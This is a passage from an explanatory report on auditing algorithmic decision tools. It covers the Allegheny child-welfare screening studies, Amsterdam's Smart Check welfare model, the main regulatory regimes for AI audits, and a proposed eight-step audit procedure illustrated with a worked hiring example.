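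However, screeners did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all the reports that it showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked as mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

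De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the screeners did so well. The screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were often correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is uncertain whether newer staff would do as well. Most of the tool's errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence about how people respond to a badly broken model.

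A second group of researchers studied whether screeners reduced racial disparities. After they published their study in 2022, county employees told them that the data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis on the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

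| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Children reported while the tool was in use | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Investigated before the tool (Black / white) | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
| Investigated by screeners with the tool (Black / white) | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Would have been investigated by the tool alone (Black / white) | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Accuracy of screeners with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
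| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The main finding held in the corrected data, where the gap between Black and white children is 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for screeners using it. But "the tool alone" refers to a policy the county never adopted, which was to investigate every child with a high-risk label. The gap before the tool was 7.8 points, so the disparity in actual decisions hardly changed. Screeners kept the tool from widening the gap, which is a more modest achievement than the original study's title, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, might suggest.

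The comparison of accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from it. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal and screeners have aims besides predicting removals. The apparent rise in investigations disappeared too. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) likewise describes a Stanford evaluation that found no overall increase.

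People still disagree about what these results mean for the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) presents it as ironic that the county introduced an algorithm and then needed screeners to correct the algorithm's biases. The county has defended the tool against several critics, and accuses the writer Virginia Eubanks of "numerous inaccuracies" on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The data in both override studies predate December 2018, when the county introduced a second version of the tool.

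The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, but another US county ran one with a similar tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers chose whether to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of families, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

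The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped indirectly, by drawing attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Disparities in harm between groups also halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. One of the tool's developers co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, but the researchers registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records, which the tool had not been trained to predict.

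### Testing whether human oversight works

An auditor in that trial who judged the social workers by how often they followed the score would have missed the benefit. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is easy to calculate from a log but is not very informative by itself. Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Recruiter 1 | Recruiter 2 |
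|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations overridden | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 of 100 (10%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |

Recruiter 1's overrides are no better than random, while Recruiter 2 catches more than half of the errors. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant errors. The auditor takes past applications whose correct answers are known, changes some of the scores, and mixes the altered applications with unaltered ones. Some altered scores should be too high and others too low, because reviewers may catch one kind of error and miss the other, as they did in Allegheny County. The errors should also vary in size.

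The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If a recruiter catches 30 out of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. Planting errors in live decisions could harm people, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomised trial of that kind unethical in child protection. Practice cases are safer, though staff who know a case is not real may be more careful or less careful than usual.

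When reviewers miss planted errors, the auditor should find out why. The log may show that they spend twenty seconds on each applicant or never open the CV. They may need a supervisor's signature to disagree with the model, or have a target for the number of cases they close. These are faults in the institution, and retraining the model would not correct them.

Overrides can also undo a model's fairness. Suppose the ranking tool recommends half of each group, 4,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. The recruiter rejects 400 of the recommended applicants from group A and 300 from group B, then adds 400 from group A and 20 from group B whom the tool had not recommended. The final selection rates are 50% for group A and 36% for group B, a ratio of 0.72, although the ratio for the tool's recommendations was 1. The auditor should therefore count overrides in each direction for each group.

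### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications combines these problems. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, reconstructed the project for MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were flagging applications for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors.

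Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postal codes. But the labels came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The training data also differed greatly from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

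At the model level, the city ran the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. How the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compared depended on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
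| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

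To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases according to the applicant's nationality and the investigation's result. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not examined.

The city completed several impact assessments and consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The *Researchworthiness* entry in its Algorithm Register describes how people would oversee the model. One employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also receive training and instructions to stop them from trusting the model too much.

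The people the model would assess had less influence. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but continued. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

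The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Guo and Geiger, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for ordinary applicants. The unusual training data make this plausible. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that need investigation and 30% of the others. If half of 1,000 applications need investigation, it flags 550, and 27% of those flags are wrong. If only 70 need investigation, it flags 335, and 83% of those flags are wrong. Someone who had compared the training data with the city's normal caseload could have predicted the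 excess before the pilot, and raising the cut-off would have reduced it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. In an invented example with 800 men and 800 women, the model wrongly flags 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated both groups equally, so 1,600 applications may be too few to rule out chance.

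The city's own account, openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts of the pilot's design also differ. Guo and Geiger write that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports states in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, on different applicants.

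The reporters' figures have limits too. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce every number exactly.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition for continuing, and it could not show with certainty that the model met that condition. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

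The city had someone with the power to stop the system, and he stopped it. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still describes it as better than a staff member at choosing which applications to investigate. The screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

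## What laws and standards require auditors to check

Amsterdam set its own condition for continuing with Smart Check, but other organisations have to meet conditions set by a legislature, regulator or customer. The table compares the main regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Layers and properties | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems | All four layers and all four properties | For hiring tools, the supplier itself | Regulators on request; the public sees a database entry | Repair, withdrawal, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
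| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose models | Model, developer and a summary of the training data; compliance, plus safety for the most capable models | The developer; the European Commission can run its own evaluations | The Commission; companies that build on the model receive documentation | An order to change, restrict or recall the model, or a fine with the same maximum |
| **EU Digital Services Act**, for the largest platforms and search engines | Application and institution; compliance, including the handling of risks to fundamental rights | An outside auditor, every year | Regulators; the public sees an edited report | A written response within a month; a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the law |
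| **Local Law 144**, for hiring tools in New York City | The tool's output; fairness by sex, race and ethnicity | An outside auditor, every year | The public sees a summary | No pass mark; up to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit or notice |
| **SR 26-2**, US guidance on banks' models | Data, model and institution; mainly stability | The bank's own staff or experts it hires | The bank's managers, and supervisors who ask | No penalty for departing from the guidance itself |
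| **Illinois SB 315**, for developers of the most advanced models | Model and developer; compliance with safety duties | An outside auditor, every year | The public, under the law's publication rules | State authorities can enforce the duty |
| **White House accord**, for six AI companies | Developer and its safety controls; compliance | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | No penalty, because the pledges are voluntary |
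| **ISO/IEC 42001**, a standard for managing AI | Institution; compliance with the standard | A certification body | The organisation sees the findings; customers see the certificate | Repair, or loss of the certificate |
| **ISO/IEC 42006**, a standard for certifiers | The certification body; compliance with the standard | An accreditation body | Customers can check who is accredited | Repair, or loss of accreditation |

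### Hiring tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. In the hiring example, the supplier is the "provider" under the Act because it develops and sells the tool, and the employer is the "deployer" because it uses the tool.

The supplier must manage risks for as long as the tool is in use and test it against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The supplier's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the supplier must check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, override it and stop it. The tool must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. A quality management system sets out the procedures and responsibilities for this work. After release, the supplier must keep collecting data on how the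 tool performs, including data from employers.

These duties cover all four layers but set almost no numerical thresholds. The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio, a maximum gap in error rates or a minimum share of errors that recruiters must catch. The supplier chooses the measures, and common measures of fairness conflict, so two suppliers could test the same model with different measures and reach opposite findings.

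Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For hiring tools, the supplier does this check itself, then signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. An employer therefore can't infer from a tool's high-risk classification that an outsider has examined it.

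The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it and tell applicants about it. If the employer has reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights, the employer must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator. This provides a legal way for findings made at the employer to reach the supplier.

Hiring tools do not yet have to meet the European Union's high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include employment, according to an article in the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

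If a supplier puts its tool on the market before December 2027, the requirements apply only once it significantly changes the design. A supplier that retrains its model every month may therefore have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change, and perhaps defend that decision in court. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

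### Several supervisors for one tool

The general-purpose language model that the ranking tool is built on falls under a separate part of the Act. Its developer must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning serious harms on a large scale. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer.

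National authorities supervise the supplier and the employer. If the supplier belonged to the same corporate group as the model's developer, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool as well as the model, but a national authority would still supervise the employer. Two or three regulators can therefore oversee the parties involved in one hiring decision.

The European Union's amendments help companies and public bodies share evidence. A tool's supplier and the developer of its model must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will get. Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the tool. The AI Office can appoint outside auditors and must share what they find with the relevant national authorities.

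Other provisions make a coordinated audit harder. To test for bias, the supplier or the employer may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if no other data would suffice. But no other party may receive or access these data, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended. The employer therefore could not use this provision to send the supplier each applicant's ethnicity, and an auditor who returned a year later might find no data to repeat the test with. Sharing only group totals may avoid the problem if nobody can identify an individual from them.

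### Outside audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires an annual independent audit, which the AI Act does not require for hiring tools. This requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn, where our employer might advertise its vacancies.

The platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including discrimination. The auditor then examines whether the platform has met its obligations under the law and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the platform has a month to report what it will change or to justify leaving something unchanged. It publishes the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

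Such an audit could cover the system that decides which users see a job advertisement, but it would not cover the employer's choice among applicants.

The two EU laws overlap when a platform contains an AI system. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, assessment of that system then starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. The preamble also restricts regulators, who may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

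### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 is much narrower, but it took effect in July 2023, so there is evidence of how it works in practice. An employer in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and the employer publishes a summary and notifies candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the employer might be breaking others.

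New York City's AI hiring law applies only to tools that replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it. A tool meets this test, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several could conclude that the law does not apply.

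For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose that 4,080 of group A's 8,000 applicants and 920 of group B's 2,000 score above the median. The rates are 51% and 46%, a ratio of 0.90. If the employer interviews only the top 1,000 applicants, 880 from group A and 120 from group B, the rates are 11% and 6%, a ratio of 0.55, but the published audit would contain only the first ratio.

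### How far employers complied

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that has no duty under it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

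Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. (Not all such software falls under the law.)

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can affect a large share of audits. Some ratios will also be low by chance in small groups. The published audits may look better than unpublished ones, since an employer with poor results has a reason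 to decide that the law does not apply to it.

Missing data make the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom k passed, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

k/(n + x) and (k + x)/(n + x),

assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. In the hiring example, the ranking tool passed 840 of group B's 2,000 applicants and half of group A's. If another 500 applicants had left the question about group membership blank, group B's rate could be anywhere from 33.6% to 53.6%, and the ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.07. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones,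 the figure would be 28%.

The source of the data is another weakness. Employers can pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can use test data when there are too few real records, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case the auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so the results give no information about the tool. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

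Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action at the time of their study. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, none of which has been tested in court. The department relies on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and that it has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

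### Model risk in US banks

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to check their models, mainly because a bad model can lose them money. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance calls for testing before use, ongoing monitoring, an inventory of models and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. Internal auditors should check whether this process works instead of repeating the tests. The same principles apply to models bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

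SR 26-2 deals with interacting parts more directly than the other regimes in the table. It advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including the risk that several models fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods.

However, SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors can act only if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance defines model risk as potential financial harm from using models, so unfair treatment of borrowers counts only if it could cost the bank money. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list SR 26-2 among the rules that shape the use of AI agents in finance, but a bank using such agents would have to design its own controls. According to KPMG (2026), the supervisors plan to request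 information on both kinds of AI.

### Audits of the most advanced models

Several US states passed laws in 2026 about outside audits of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) summarises them. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.

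Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, requiring developers of frontier models to commission independent audits every year and to publish and update a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In California, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license auditors.

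The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, covers similar topics but is not a law. It originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not yet shown how independent the auditors will be.

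A developer could satisfy the accord and have a sound plan for catastrophic risks even if its model ranked equally qualified applicants differently by race. So an audit for catastrophic risk does not show an employer that a hiring tool is fair.

### Why a certificate does not show that a model is fair

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation follows to control its development or use of AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct faults. A certification body checks whether it does these things. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, such as how competent their auditors must be.

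The standard does not set a minimum level of fairness for a model. Suppose the supplier's policy is to calculate impact ratios every quarter and have a committee review any ratio below 0.8. The committee reviews a ratio of 0.70, decides to accept the risk and records its reasons. The certifier finds the calculation, minutes and signature that the policy requires. The supplier could then keep its certificate without raising the ratio.

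The certificate may not cover the model that a buyer cares about. An organisation can choose to certify only part of its business, and auditors usually examine only a sample. If they picked five of the supplier's forty models at random, there would be a seven in eight chance that they would not examine the ranking tool.

A certificate is still useful because it is evidence that somebody is responsible for each model and that the supplier has a way to handle complaints, both of which make repairs more likely. But the employer should also ask for the certificate's scope and for test results on the model it is buying. Certification also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Only European standards that the Commission has formally referenced for the purpose create a legal presumption that a system complies.

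### Applying the rules to the hiring example

Suppose the employer uses the same tool to hire in New York and Paris, and the supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In New York, an auditor would calculate the ratio for the ranking tool, and the employer would publish the result, 0.84. In Paris, from December 2027, the supplier itself would test the tool and the employer would monitor its use. The Commission would supervise the language model's developer, which might also have a safety auditor under the Illinois law or the accord. SR 26-2 would apply only if the employer were a bank, and perhaps not even then, because the tool is built on generative AI.

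These regimes overlap mostly in their paperwork. The supplier could use the same test results, complaint files and records of model versions for the AI Act, its ISO certificate and the New York audit, but it could not simply reuse one regime's conclusions for another because the definitions differ.

| Term | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Systems that infer outputs from inputs | Tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision | Complex quantitative methods, but not generative or agentic AI |
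| The harm in question | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Unequal selection or scoring rates | Financial harm from using models |
| Groups to compare | Any group that EU discrimination law protects, including by age and disability | Sex, race and ethnicity | None specified |

A simple filter, such as the rule that removed applicants with a gap in their employment history, can fall outside all three definitions. If the employer wrote that rule by hand and applied it before the CVs reached the tool, it would not be an AI system, an automated hiring tool under the New York law, or a model under the banking guidance. The New York auditor would start counting after the filter, so the ratio of 0.78 that the filter produced would not appear anywhere.

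No regime in the table requires anyone to calculate the ratio of 0.70 for the whole process. General discrimination law can still hold the employer responsible for the disparity, but usually only after someone has noticed it and complained. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, whose legal basis the Justice Department now disputes, did tell US employers to compare selection rates for the total process, and to examine the separate stages if the total showed a disparity.

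When many employers buy the same tool, each employer monitors its own use and the supplier monitors the product, but nobody has to check whether the same people are being rejected everywhere.

### Sector rules or a common audit

One response to these gaps is a single audit for all AI systems. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that governments should require audits by professional auditors who follow common standards under public oversight, as in financial accounting. Each audit would cover data, model and deployment. They imagine an insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of a city. Customers complain, and an auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then traces it to data from a time when more young drivers lived in those areas. Someone who examined only the prices could have found the disparity but not its cause. The example is invented, however,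 and assumes that the insurer would open its systems to the auditor.

Supporters of sector rules reply that the same error has different consequences in a bank, a hospital and a factory, and that existing regulators already know their industries. Companies also complain about having to prove the same thing twice. The EU has moved partly towards this view. The 2026 amendments largely move machinery from the AI Act to machinery law, which will gain its own AI requirements. They also require the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

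A common audit also needs agreement on what to test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) observes that there is little agreement about the key risks and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty to audit achieves little if the law lets employers set the scope and accepts almost any data.

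Still, much of the evidence means the same thing in every sector, including counts of who entered and left each stage and records of when the model changed. Legislators could standardise these records and leave the thresholds to each sector. Hiring is a good test of this idea because it happens in every sector. Under sector rules alone, a bank and a supermarket could face different requirements for checking the same ranking tool, although a rejected applicant would suffer the same harm from either.

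## Joining separate audits into one procedure

If every sector kept the same records, auditors could compare their findings more easily. Somebody would still have to decide who tests which part of a system and who needs to be told the result.

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing this work into three kinds of audit, because one company usually develops a large language model and many others build products on it.

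| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | A full report for the directors, with selected evidence for regulators and companies that build on the model |
| **Model** | The trained model's performance, robustness, truthfulness and tendency to leak its training data | The model and its training data, but not the developer's internal procedures | A report on the model's abilities and limits |
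| **Application** | Whether a product is lawful, suits the model's intended uses, and harms anyone | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | A public summary, and logs of the product's effects |

The auditors then exchange results. In the hiring case, a model auditor might report that the language model often misreads CVs with unusual layouts. The application auditor would check whether the supplier had allowed for this when it built the ranking tool. Logs of how the tool treated applicants would go to the language model's developer, which could use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditor would check whether the developer has a procedure for using such logs.

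Sending application auditors' findings back to data and model auditors matters most for fairness. Mökander and colleagues leave most of the work on discrimination to application auditors, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the law. However, the cause of discrimination may lie in the training data, which an application auditor may never see.

The blueprint does not settle who should conduct the audits or how to make anyone act on the findings. Mökander and colleagues want independent outsiders to conduct all three audits, but not necessarily the same ones, because few organisations have all the skills needed. They list private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations as candidates. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extend the plan to systems that produce images,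 audio and code, and again leave this question open.

The governance audits cover only the developer of the language model. Mökander and colleagues considered extending them to companies that build on the model, but thought this too difficult because there are so many of them. As a result, nobody would have a clear duty to examine the employer's recruiters. Training data, by contrast, fall under both governance and model audits, so each auditor might assume that the other had checked them. The blueprint draws on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on a trial.

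### Many auditors, little organisation

Davis and colleagues reviewed audits that examine how AI systems fit together. They collected 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and kept 58. These audits examine connections between components of one system (such as a parser and a ranking model), between a system and its surroundings (such as a ranked list and the recruiter who uses it), and between AI systems (such as a ranking tool and the language model it runs on).

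In 38 of the 58 documents (65.5%), people in several roles share the work of auditing. Only four of the 58 (6.9%) contain task lists or requirements that organise this work. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and those that do rarely specify the auditor's position or skills. It is therefore often unclear who leads the audit and who is accountable for the result.

Companies also seldom cooperate. Only about a quarter of the documents describe a role for outside suppliers, and developers of general-purpose models rarely worked with the companies that build on those models to trace risks between them. Auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics, for example, examined only one of its products because they could not access other tools.

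These figures reflect academic publications more than current practice. The review appeared in August 2026, but Davis and colleagues finished their searches in November 2024. Most of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one. A team can also cooperate well without publishing a task list.

### A procedure in eight steps

None of these sources gives a complete sequence from the first plan to the final opinion. The steps below combine published proposals with new links between them, and the full sequence is untested. Each step ends with a note on its origin.

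1. Map the components, the organisations that control them and what passes between them. The map should begin where people or data enter the process, even if no AI is involved at that point. Mapping is a stage in the 2020 framework for internal audits by Raji and colleagues, and Davis and colleagues cite later work that draws AI supply chains as networks of components and their owners. The starting point is a synthesis.

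2. Give every cell of the layer-and-property grid one owner, and do the same for every join between layers. An owner can ask for help, but must either report a result or report that nobody examined the cell. This step is a synthesis, and it responds to the unclear leadership that Davis and colleagues found.

3. Fix the criteria and thresholds before anyone sees the results, and record the reason for each. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose a standard place to record these reasons. Setting a threshold for the whole process as well as for each part is a synthesis.

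4. Collect the tests, documents and findings in one evidence file, and keep the old versions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest sharing evidence between audits of different layers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, add that every important record should declare whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what was left out and why.

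5. Test the parts, then the joins, then the whole. Davis and colleagues identify the joins. The order is a synthesis, chosen because the results for the parts predict a result for the whole, and a wrong prediction shows that the auditors have missed something.

6. Pass each finding to every owner whose own result depends on it. Mökander and colleagues propose this exchange between their three kinds of audit. Applying it to individual cells is a synthesis.

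7. Settle conflicts according to their cause. If two auditors disagree about a fact, they should repeat the test on the same version and data. If they used different criteria, the criteria fixed in step 3 decide. If a repair improves one property and worsens another, a named manager should choose, and the auditors should record the cost. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The rest is a synthesis.

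8. Issue one opinion and state its limits. Brundage and colleagues call for a standard report with the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Issuing one opinion about several organisations, with each cell marked as met, not met or unexamined, is a synthesis.

### Tracing a low interview rate back to a filter

Suppose the employer, the supplier and their auditors follow these steps for the hiring tool. They set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 for each part and for the whole process. The auditor who tests the ranking tool finds a ratio of 0.84, and the auditor who examines the recruiter finds 0.83, so both parts pass.

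To test the whole process, a third auditor starts from the employer's inbox. The employer interviewed 2,160 of the 8,000 applicants from group A (27%) and 294 of the 2,000 from group B (14.7%), so group B's interview rate was 0.54 times group A's.

That is too low for the two known stages to explain, since 0.84 and 0.83 multiply to 0.70. The remaining factor, 0.54 divided by 0.70, or about 0.78, must come from a stage nobody has tested. The owner of the data pipeline traces a sample of applications forward from the inbox and finds that many never reached the ranking model. The supplier's software had removed everyone with a gap in their employment history, applying the same rule the supplier had used to clean its training data.

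| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Left after the filter | 7,200 (90%) | 1,400 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Passed by the ranking tool | 3,600 (50%) | 588 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Interviewed, as a share of those passed | 2,160 (60%) | 294 (50%) | 0.83 |
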